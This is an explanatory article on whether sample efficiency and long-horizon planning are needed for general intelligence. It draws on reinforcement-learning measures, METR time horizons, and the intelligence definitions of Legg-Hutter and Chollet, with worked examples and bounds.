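# Sample efficiency and long-horizon planning as requirements for general intelligence

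## What sample efficiency and planning horizon mean

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers argue that a generally intelligent system must be able to learn new things from little data, which is called sample efficiency, and to choose its actions by their long-term consequences, which is called long-horizon planning. They also argue that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do neither the way people do. If they are right, these models are not generally intelligent, however well they score on tests.

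The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a teenager can learn to drive a car with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data to train their self-driving systems, even counting the teenager's sixteen or so years of moving about in the physical world as data. He cites no figures from either company.

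People debate both whether general intelligence requires these abilities and whether current models have them. These are separate questions, so someone can think that today's models learn very slowly and still expect them to do most human work.

### Sample efficiency as a curve

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Because both data and skill vary, a curve shows it most fully, with data on the horizontal axis and skill on the vertical axis. Suppose two learners study labelled photographs of chiffchaffs and willow warblers, small birds that look almost alike, then try to identify the birds in new ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

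| Photographs studied | Learner A, correct answers | Learner B, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 80% | 51% |
| 200 | 90% | 60% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 80% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 95% |

Learners A and B perform equally well when tested only at the end. But A reached 80% after 20 photographs and B only after 2,000, so A was a hundred times as sample-efficient at that level. At 95%, A no longer has an advantage. A single figure for a learner's sample efficiency therefore means little without the skill level at which it was measured.

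For reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward instead of by example, Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, wrote this down as a formula:

sample efficiency = 1 / (number of samples the algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task)

An algorithm that needs twice as many samples to reach the same score is half as efficient. Dorner preferred this measure to comparing scores at a fixed amount of data, because twice the score in a game need not mean twice the skill. The choice of measure affects how researchers judge progress. From 2015 on, the most ambitious projects on a standard set of Atari games raised their training data from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, which is 47.6 years of play. Dorner attributed roughly half of the progress in scores to the extra samples. Efficiency also improved, and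 the number of frames an algorithm needed to match one 2015 system halved about every 11 months.

Other measures use the whole learning curve. In teacher-student curriculum learning, an RL agent trains on easier tasks before the target task. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) subtracts the area under the agent's learning curve without this preparation from the area with it. In one simple environment the result was negative for the teacher's first 400 steps, so the preparation initially put the agent behind. Theorists also use a related term, sample complexity, which *Is Q-Learning Provably Efficient?* (2020) defines as the minimum number of inputs that guarantees a probably approximately correct answer. Unlike sample efficiency, which researchers measure in a particular learner, sample complexity is a mathematical guarantee.

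The curve depends heavily on the learner's prior, which is what it assumes or already knows before it sees any data on the task. A strong prior can make up for a great deal of data. If A is a birdwatcher with ten years' experience of other warblers, the 20 photographs no longer seem to be all the data A needed to learn the skill. A measure of sample efficiency can include or leave out the data that went into the prior, and it is easy to confuse the two counts with language models.

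### Three places to measure learning from data

A language model starts with random values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely.

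Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller collection of chosen examples, such as answers that human experts wrote for the purpose. They also use RL, in which the model makes many rollouts (complete attempts at a task), a checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Patel describes RL as a way of manufacturing data. Developers use computing power to find good rollouts, and the model then learns to predict them much as it learned to predict internet text. This doesn't work if the model has no chance of reaching a correct solution, because there is no successful rollout to learn from.

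All of this is training-time learning, which changes the model's parameters. In ordinary use the parameters stay fixed, but the model can still adapt to a task from the text or observations in its current input, which researchers call in-context learning. A count of the samples a model uses can therefore start at any of three points.

Sample efficiency can be measured by counting all the data a model has trained on since its parameters were random. By Patel's figures, that count is tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for a leading model, compared with about 200 million for a person growing up. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and amount of training data, describe this learning from scratch. A small data count can be misleading if it leaves out pretraining. *AI Learning Efficiency* argues that any system that acquires reasonable language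 ability without billions of tokens of training data must either start from a pretrained model, which has already seen more data, or use different techniques from today's language models.

The comparison can also start after pretraining and cover only the data that adds one more skill. Patel thinks models still do worse than people on this measure. He writes that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while AI developers pay at least hundreds of experts per skill for examples and scoring guides. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, whereas one common RL method has the model produce hundreds to thousands of rollouts for each task.

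The count can also cover a single prompt, where the data are the examples in the model's input or the moves it makes in an unfamiliar game. *Sensi* (2026) describes a game-playing agent built on a language model that completed its learning program in about 32 actions, where another system reportedly needed 1,600 to 3,000 per game. The paper presents this as a 50- to 94-fold gain in sample efficiency. But the agent had learned incorrect facts about the game, so its fast finish doesn't show that it reached a given level of skill quickly. Action efficiency is a stricter measure, since it is the number of actions a player needs to *solve* an unfamiliar game, compared with the number needed by people playing it for the first time.

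Learning within a prompt does not change a model's parameters, so it does not by itself carry over to the next task. Continual learning means that a model keeps acquiring knowledge and skills after deployment and retains them across tasks, as an employee does in the first months of a job.

Much of the dispute about sample efficiency comes from mixing these counts. One person describes a model that plays an invented card game correctly after reading one page of rules. Another replies that the model needed trillions of tokens first. Both can be right, because the first is counting within a prompt and the second is counting from scratch. The driving example can mix counts in the same way. Twenty hours is what a sixteen-year-old needs to add a skill, while a self-driving company's entire data set is closer to a count from scratch, so it matters that Patel's comparison includes the sixteen years.

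### Planning horizon and world models

Sample efficiency concerns how an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions, acquires its skill. The planning horizon is how far ahead the agent considers the consequences of an action. A driver who considers only the next ten seconds stays in the faster lane, while one who considers the next five minutes accepts a small delay and moves over early for an upcoming exit.

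RL usually builds the horizon into the goal with a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The agent tries to maximize

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of the same reward today. With γ = 0.99 it still counts for about 37%. A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 10 steps in one case and 100 in the other.

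In model-free RL, the agent learns which actions earn reward by trying them, and never builds a predictor of its surroundings. This is simple, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each improvement requires sampling, and large problems require many samples before the agent's behaviour settles. Model-based RL uses a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen after each possible action, to plan or to practise on simulated experience. The agent acts for a while, fits the model to the states and rewards that followed each action, and then tries out further actions in the model instead of in the world. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes the field as a combination of RL and planning. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adopts the broad definition of planning from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook: any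 method that uses a model to produce or improve a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions.

A good world model can make an agent better at looking ahead and also more sample-efficient, because practice inside the model uses no real experience. Errors in a bad world model pass into the policy and make it worse. According to the same survey, an agent can partly remedy this by planning, taking a few real actions, and then planning again from its new state.

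However, a system can have a long planning horizon without simulating every step. Chess programs have long combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which scores each resulting position. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The program stops searching after some number of moves and uses the score instead of simulating the rest of the game. A model-free agent can likewise take distant rewards into account if it has had enough experience to learn which early actions lead to them. So a system may take the future into account even when there is evidence that it does not simulate it.

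### METR's time horizon

The planning horizon is easy to confuse with the time horizon, a measure that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, though for some tasks it has only an estimate. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

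One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), describes it as the amount of serial human labour that the AI can replace with a 50% success rate. It does not record how far ahead the model looks or how long it can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would work by trial and error. A task that takes a person two hours may therefore require relatively few decisions from the model.

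Still, the two are related. METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. Success at such work is indirect evidence that a model can stay on course, though the model might also succeed because it saw many similar systems in training.

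Time horizons need careful interpretation because an agent's success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. A GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on around a third of the tasks in the range from 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Equal multiples of human time also don't add equal difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. These results mainly concern software tasks with automatic scoring. METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI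 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Three senses of general intelligence

Neither "general intelligence" nor "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has an agreed definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. It also describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's claim to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People mostly agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether that counted. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion to people using different definitions without saying so. Three senses of the term matter for the argument about learning and planning.

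One way to define general intelligence is by the range of tasks a system performs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an example from surveys of experts: a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". It also describes a test-based version, which divides human cognition into ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception. Under this definition, how much data the system learned from doesn't matter. Sample efficiency is a requirement only if a system can't cover the tasks without it.

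A second sense is the ability to acquire new skills. *AI Learning Efficiency* argues that a system that can't learn may have particular capabilities people would call intelligent, but its intelligence is narrow by definition. This usage makes learning part of the meaning of general intelligence, but leaves open how much data the system may use to learn and in which of the three places to count that data. Some researchers doubt that "general" fits either usage. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human abilities are not truly general, and cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem.

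The remaining sense is the ability to reach goals in many environments. It applies to agents, so a system that answers questions well but never acts might not qualify. Consequences are part of this definition because an agent reaches a goal through the effects of its actions. The planning horizon an agent needs depends on its goals. It can keep a room at a steady temperature by looking only minutes ahead, but it would need to look much further ahead to run a farm.

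## The case that a general intelligence must learn from little data

People who think that a general intelligence must learn from little data usually argue from what the world is like. In its strongest form, their argument is:

1. The world keeps producing situations for which no large data set exists.
2. A generally intelligent agent has to cope with such situations.
3. It cannot cope with them using only what it already knows.
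4. So it has to learn about them from few examples.

The argument needs the premise about existing knowledge, because an agent that already knew enough would have nothing to learn. The requirement limits only the number of examples from the new situation, so a language model pretrained on trillions of tokens could still meet it.

### Whether the premises hold

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several examples of scarce data. Therapists don't record most psychotherapy sessions, to protect privacy. Companies and governments negotiate in private. A factory worker may use a tool that hardly anyone has filmed. Jobs also change, so even a large data set can be out of date.

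Developers can produce some of this scarce data by paying experts for examples or building simulations. They might also run many copies of a model in different workplaces and pool what the copies learn, a possibility Patel raises in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, his November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. A case that one therapist sees once in a career might come up every day across a million copies. But neither method helps much with a situation that is new to everyone and needs an immediate response, such as the first days of an epidemic or a rival's new strategy.

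A general intelligence can't be required to cope with all of these situations, because people couldn't meet that requirement. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, lists problems that human minds handle badly, such as planning more than a few years ahead, multiplying ten-digit numbers and navigating in four dimensions. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. So the premise is plausible only for situations that people can learn to handle.

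Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, question whether any single system needs to be general. They propose a society of small models, each trained on one field, and a coordinating model that sends each part of a question to the right specialist. For example, a question about a new drug would go partly to a legal model and partly to a biochemistry model. They argue that if such a society outperformed large general models in every field, a single general model would be unnecessary. However, situations outside every specialist's field would still arise, and someone would have to gather sources and build a new specialist. Either people do this, in which case they do the learning, or the society does it unaided and therefore needs the ability to learn, even though no single model in it does.

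The claim that existing knowledge isn't enough is harder to judge, because few situations are new in every respect. Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Universal Intelligence* that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable chess player if the rules changed, whereas IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Kasparov would have to learn the new rules but could use much of what he knew about chess. The number of examples an agent needs in a new situation therefore depends on how well it learns and on how much of its knowledge still applies.

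### How much data a prior can save

Learning theory makes the trade between prior knowledge and data exact in a simple case. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set of possible rules, H, which contains the correct one. It sees m randomly chosen examples and keeps only the rules that fit them all. Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and fits all m with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With |H| rules in the set, the chance that any bad rule survives is less than |H|e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

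m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. Suppose we want a rule that is right at least 95% of the time, and accept a 5% risk of ending up with a worse one. Then ε and δ are both 0.05.

| Possible rules | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | about 199 |
| 2^100 | about 1,450 |
| 2^1,000 | about 13,900 |

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules, so each doubling of the rules adds about 14 examples. A prior that rules out all but 2^10 of 2^100 possible rules therefore reduces the number needed by about 1,250. A birdwatcher who knows that leg colour and wing length separate chiffchaffs from willow warblers has this sort of advantage, because she can ignore every rule about background foliage.

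The formula gives a number of examples that is always enough, but a particular learner may need fewer. It applies only if later cases come from the same source as the examples. A prior helps only if it leaves the correct rule in the set, because a learner whose prior excludes that rule cannot find it with any amount of data.

An agent may pick up a new task from a few examples because it learned a great deal beforehand, not because it has a better way of learning. A large pretrained model, for example, might start most new tasks with a small set of plausible rules. This weakens the argument that an agent must learn as people do if it must learn from few examples.

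But no prior is useful for every problem, as the no-free-lunch theorem shows. Suppose a learner has seen yes-or-no labels for seven of ten objects. There are eight ways to label the other three. If all eight are equally likely, every method of guessing gets 1.5 of the three right on average, so the seven known labels don't help. To do better, the learner has to assume that some of the eight are more likely than others, and be right about which ones.

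As Chollet points out, the theorem averages over all possible problems as if each were equally likely, but in our universe they are not. Physical laws make some patterns far more common than others. The theorem therefore does not rule out a learner that does well on most problems anyone will meet, as long as its prior suits this world.

Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, derive a related limit for models that must infer their task from a prompt. If a family of tasks is more varied than a prompt can convey, different tasks lead to the same prompt, and further training can't help the model determine which one the user has in mind. For example, a patient's pain varies continuously, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. A model that sees only the number must treat everyone who reports a seven alike, although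 their conditions differ. The limit applies to any learner given a short description, including a doctor who sees only the number, so it gives no reason to think that people learn better than models.

Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, provides an answer to how little data an ideal learner could manage with. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, while a random string of that length almost certainly has no short program. Solomonoff's method considers every computable hypothesis about where the data come from and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

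Suppose the data are a sequence of yeses and noes that follows a fixed rule, and the method always predicts the answer whose hypotheses have more total weight. Each mistake eliminates hypotheses that held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after n mistakes at most 2^(−n) is left. The true rule, which is K bits long, keeps its weight of 2^(−K), so n can't be larger than K. If the rule takes 100 bits to write down, the method makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

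Solomonoff proved a similar bound for sequences that involve chance. Let μ_t be the true probability of a yes at step t, given the sequence so far, and M_t the probability that the method assigns to it. Then

expected sum over all steps of (M_t − μ_t)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

where K(μ) is the complexity of the process that generates the sequence. For a 100-bit process, the expected total is at most about 35, even over an endless sequence.

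Near-ideal sample efficiency is therefore possible in principle, but no computer can run the method exactly. Finding the shortest program means trying all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever finish. Closer approximations need more computing power. The complexities also depend on the programming language. Changing the language shifts every K by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters over a long sequence but can matter a great deal when there is little data. Solomonoff's method therefore still needs a prior, in the form of a choice of language.

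### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter, who later became senior researchers at Google DeepMind, use the same weights to turn the ability to reach goals in many environments into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. The sum covers every computable environment in which the total reward never exceeds 1, and simpler environments carry more weight. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. An agent that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

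The formula has no term for data, but slow learning still lowers the score, because a slow learner misses rewards while it learns. In one of their examples, an agent has two possible actions and earns 2^(−k) in step k if it does not repeat its previous action. An agent that alternates from step 3 onwards earns a total of 0.25 from then on. One that repeats a single action for ten steps and alternates only from step 11 earns less than 0.001 in all.

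This environment gives its rewards early. Others might give none for the first million steps, which would give a slow learner time to catch up. But because the total reward can't exceed 1, every environment eventually has almost none left to give, and an agent that hasn't learned by then can gain almost nothing by learning later.

However, what an agent knew at the start does not lower its score. If the agent is a fully trained language model, the trillions of tokens it trained on do not count against it. The measure therefore supports requiring an agent to learn quickly in new environments, but not requiring it to have learned everything from little data.

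Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The choice of weights matters because an agent with extensive specialised knowledge could outrank a faster learner if complex environments counted for more. The measure is also not easy to turn into a test, as Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). It is only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value without ever being sure of reaching it.

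### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet, who was at Google when he wrote his paper, does count prior knowledge and data. He defines the intelligence of a system as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. In simplified form, each task contributes

value of the skill reached × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

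and the system's intelligence is the average over tasks. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that the system might go through, weighted by their probability.

Chollet defines the terms using a version of Kolmogorov complexity:

- **Priors** are the share of the shortest solution to the task that the system already contains. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a large system loses little for knowing about other things.
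- **Experience** is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives in training. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a course and a slow learner needs a hundred, Chollet counts ten steps for one and a hundred for the other.
- **Generalization difficulty** is the share of the solution still missing when one has the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if that program already works in the test.

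Suppose two systems with priors of 0.1 reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. The first needed experience of 0.4 and the second needed 0.9. The fraction is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 for the first and 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5 for the second. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can calculate the real ones exactly because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Chollet proposed a set of puzzles called ARC as a practical test.

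Chollet counts data because enough of it can produce any level of skill without improving the ability to generalize. He asks the reader to imagine a program that stores each situation from its training together with the right response. For a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the response. Given enough recorded play, such a program can master any video game, because some stored situation will always be close to the current one. More data makes it play better, but it still only copies the nearest case. In Chollet's formula, the extra data lowers the program's score by adding to experience and by reducing the generalization difficulty, since training now covers almost everything in the test.

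Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It played a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. After OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. The episode shows that a system can beat experts and still fail against tactics it has not encountered, though not that every system trained on large amounts of data will be so brittle. Chollet thought in 2019 that deep learning systems in general were close to his lookup program, but he allowed that methods derived from them might generalize better.

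We can't infer intelligence from skill alone. If we know only that a system plays a game well, we can't tell whether it generalizes or has seen almost every case before. Chollet thinks that people overlook this because inferring intelligence from skill works for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A chess program may have reached the same skill by a method that wouldn't help it learn anything else.

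### Sutskever and Bouchard on current systems

Sutskever told Patel that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this fundamental. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with a student who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men thought the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks that models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers gather every competition problem they can find and then generate more. This would help explain why a model might win programming contests but reintroduce a bug it had just fixed.

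An obvious reply is that evolution has given people a prior that models lack. Sutskever accepts this for vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for many millions of years, but doubts it for language, and especially for mathematics and programming. He argues that if people learn quickly and reliably in a field that did not exist until recently, they probably don't owe it to a complicated inherited prior, and may simply have a better learning method.

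The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a recent field can still draw on old abilities. Chollet compares the mind with the body, which evolved for life on the savanna but can also climb Everest and play basketball. He says people are good at finding short routes because the task overlaps with navigation, which evolution did prepare us for. Mathematics might similarly draw on inherited abilities for space and quantity, and programming on those for language and planning. Sutskever's argument counts against an inherited prior for programming itself, but not against a broad one that happens to help with it.

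He was also speaking in an interview about the models of 2025, and he gave no measurements. He said he had ideas about the learning principle people use but could not discuss them. He regards people as proof that such learning is possible, though he cautions that neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make this kind of learning harder to reproduce.

Bouchard argues that when we credit a person with a skill, we assume that the person can adapt, but that we tend to drop this assumption for machines. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached the game's top league after far more play than would fit into a human lifetime. Bouchard thinks that a five-game match in one sitting favours AlphaStar because its opponent has no time to study it. Over a hundred games in a month, the human would learn how AlphaStar plays and exploit its weaknesses, while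 AlphaStar would keep playing the same way.

Nobody has played the hundred-game match. Some top players have suggested that AlphaStar's win rate stopped rising because the top league is so small that the same people played it repeatedly and learned to beat it. This evidence is anecdotal, and what happened to OpenAI Five is better evidence that people can overtake a fixed opponent.

AlphaStar would lose such a match for two reasons. First, its parameters did not change between games, so it could not learn from them (a lack of continual learning). Second, Bouchard adds that even if it could, a hundred games would be far too few at its rate of learning. Only the second reason concerns sample efficiency, and it is a prediction based on how AlphaStar learned in training.

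Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* extends the criticism to language models, but goes too far in claiming that they have made no progress at all on data efficiency or generalization. One reader objected in the comments that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched people on the first version of Chollet's puzzles, which give only a few examples each. Language models can also adapt to an opponent within a prompt, which AlphaStar was not built to do. Bouchard's point about skill still holds, but whether it counts against a particular model depends on how well that model adapts.

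### Whether the definition excludes machines

A system that has learned every human job from enormous amounts of data, and does them all well, might have little intelligence by Chollet's definition. To a critic of the definition, it looks as if it was chosen to keep machines out. The writer Pamela McCorduck raised a similar suspicion earlier, complaining that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, a chorus of critics replied that it wasn't thinking.

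Chollet's reply to McCorduck is that the critics were right, because the intelligence lay with the researchers who worked out how to make a computer play chess, and the program was only their product. This is a good answer for chess but less convincing for a system that can do every job. Few people would call such a system unintelligent just because of how it had learned. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet written as a dialogue, takes the more moderate view that efficient skill acquisition is surely a manifestation of intelligence, but that it is doubtful whether the whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to it.

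Chollet says that many other definitions may be valid and that he wants his to guide research. His definition doesn't exclude machines as such. A machine that started with the same priors as a person, and learned the same tasks to the same level from the same experience, would score as high as the person. The score depends on how skill is acquired, so a human who needed 45,000 years of practice would also score low.

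Sutskever told Patel that if AGI means a finished mind that can already do everything, then "a human being is not an AGI", because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning. He prefers to think of a very capable 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel contrasted a mind that can do every job with one that can *learn* to do every job, and Sutskever agreed that he meant the latter.

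These replies show that the definition is reasonable, but not that anyone has to adopt it. Someone who cares only about whether machines will do most human work can set it aside. The better reply is that jobs change. A system that could do every job today would fall behind unless it learned from whatever data the changes supplied or its developers kept retraining it. Proponents of scaling expect that developers could always retrain it in time, so it would not need to learn as people do.

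Whether developers could retrain a model in time for a change depends on the job. A payroll clerk usually learns of new tax rules well in advance and in writing, which leaves time for retraining. A negotiator who meets an unfamiliar tactic may have only a few minutes to respond, and the only data on it is what the other side has said so far.

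## The case that a general intelligence must choose actions by their long-term consequences

A negotiator who learns quickly can still do badly if she considers only the next exchange. She might win a small concession today and lose a customer who would have paid for years. People who think that a general intelligence needs a long planning horizon argue that such cases are common. An agent can reach many goals only by taking steps that bring no benefit at first or that leave it worse off for a while. A farmer buys seed months before the harvest, and a surgeon trains for years before operating alone. An agent that considers only immediate effects will reject these steps, so it will fail at goals that people routinely reach.

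The argument doesn't apply to every task. A system that labels photographs of birds loses nothing by ignoring the future, because its label for one photograph has no effect on the next. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of problem as having a horizon of one step. An agent that knows the rewards can then choose the action with the highest immediate reward.

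An agent may also take the right early step without looking ahead. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn may be following an instinct that natural selection favoured, rather than planning for winter. Developers can similarly reward a machine directly for the early step. But this works only if natural selection has already favoured the step or the developers already know that it helps. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent has to work out for itself which early steps will help, so the argument is strongest for agents that must cope with new situations.

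### A delayed payoff

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 at every step. Option B gives a reward of −10 on the first step and 2 at every later step. After n steps, A's total is n and B's is −10 + 2(n − 1), which is 2n − 12. The totals are equal after 12 steps. After 50 steps, A's total is 50 and B's is 88.

An agent that looks 12 or fewer steps ahead therefore has no reason to choose B. Letting it choose again later doesn't help, because the loss of 10 will still be immediate and most of the benefit will still be beyond its horizon. It can go on earning half of what it could have earned for as long as it runs.

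An agent with a discount factor γ counts every future step but gives later ones less weight. The weights add up to

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is where the rule of thumb for the effective horizon comes from. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth as much to the agent as 1/(1 − γ) steps without discounting. In the example, A is worth 1/(1 − γ) and B is worth −10 + 2γ/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon, in steps | Value of A | Value of B |
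|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 11/12 (about 0.917) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 188 |

The agent prefers B once its effective horizon exceeds 12 steps, the same threshold as in the simple count. In general, the rule is only approximate because discounting has no sharp cut-off.

Raising γ makes an agent give more weight to distant rewards, but it doesn't make the agent better at predicting which actions lead to them. In the example, the agent already knows the reward from each option, but an agent usually has to find this out.

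### Why a long horizon requires learning from little data

An agent with four choices at each of 20 steps has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of actions. Suppose only one sequence succeeds, and the agent finds out only at the end whether it has succeeded. If it tries sequences at random, it will need about 1.1 trillion attempts on average. A simulator running a million attempts per second would take about 13 days. But if each attempt takes a month in the real world, the agent would need about 92 billion years, and a million copies working in parallel would still need about 92,000 years.

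Feedback after each step would greatly reduce the number of tries. If the agent learned whether each choice was correct, and could go back when it was not, it would need at most four tries at each of the 20 steps, or 80 in all. Existing knowledge would also help, but even if it settled all but five of the choices, 1,024 sequences would remain, and trying them all at one a month would take 85 years.

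For long tasks with few outcomes to learn from, an agent has to predict where its actions will lead before it tries them. It can learn to do this because the same short steps recur in many different sequences. For example, a driver in a town with 100 junctions, each with four exits, can make 20 turns in about 1.1 trillion ways, but needs to learn only where the 400 exits lead to plan any of those routes. Real tasks involve far more situations, so an agent can't learn them one at a time and has to generalize from the ones it has seen.

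An agent that must look far ahead therefore also needs sample efficiency. If it needs thousands of outcomes to learn to predict the results of month-long projects, it won't get them from its own projects in time. But it might need few outcomes of its own if it had already read thousands of accounts of similar projects.

### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that copes with a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its world, and can't rely only on reacting well to whatever it meets. Under those assumptions, such an agent is an exception to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an intelligent agent doesn't need an internal model because the world is its own best model.

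They assume a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the full current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. In one of their examples, a robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

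For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, for example, its chance must be at least 90% of the best possible agent's.

The theorem says that anyone who can observe which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can work out how its world behaves. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then

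|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The observer can recover the information from the agent's choices alone, so those choices must contain it, however developers built or trained the agent. In this sense, the agent has a world model even if nobody built one into it.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door. We give it the goal of pressing the button 100 times and correctly declaring, by its first action, whether the door will open more than r times or at most r times. A competent robot declares "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large. If it switches at r = 80, the door must open on about 80% of presses. An observer can complete the model by repeating this for every action and outcome. A less competent robot may switch slightly too early or too late, so the error depends on δ.

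For an outcome with a true probability of 0.8, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Depth of goals | Agent with at least 90% of the best possible chance | Agent with at least 10% of the best possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
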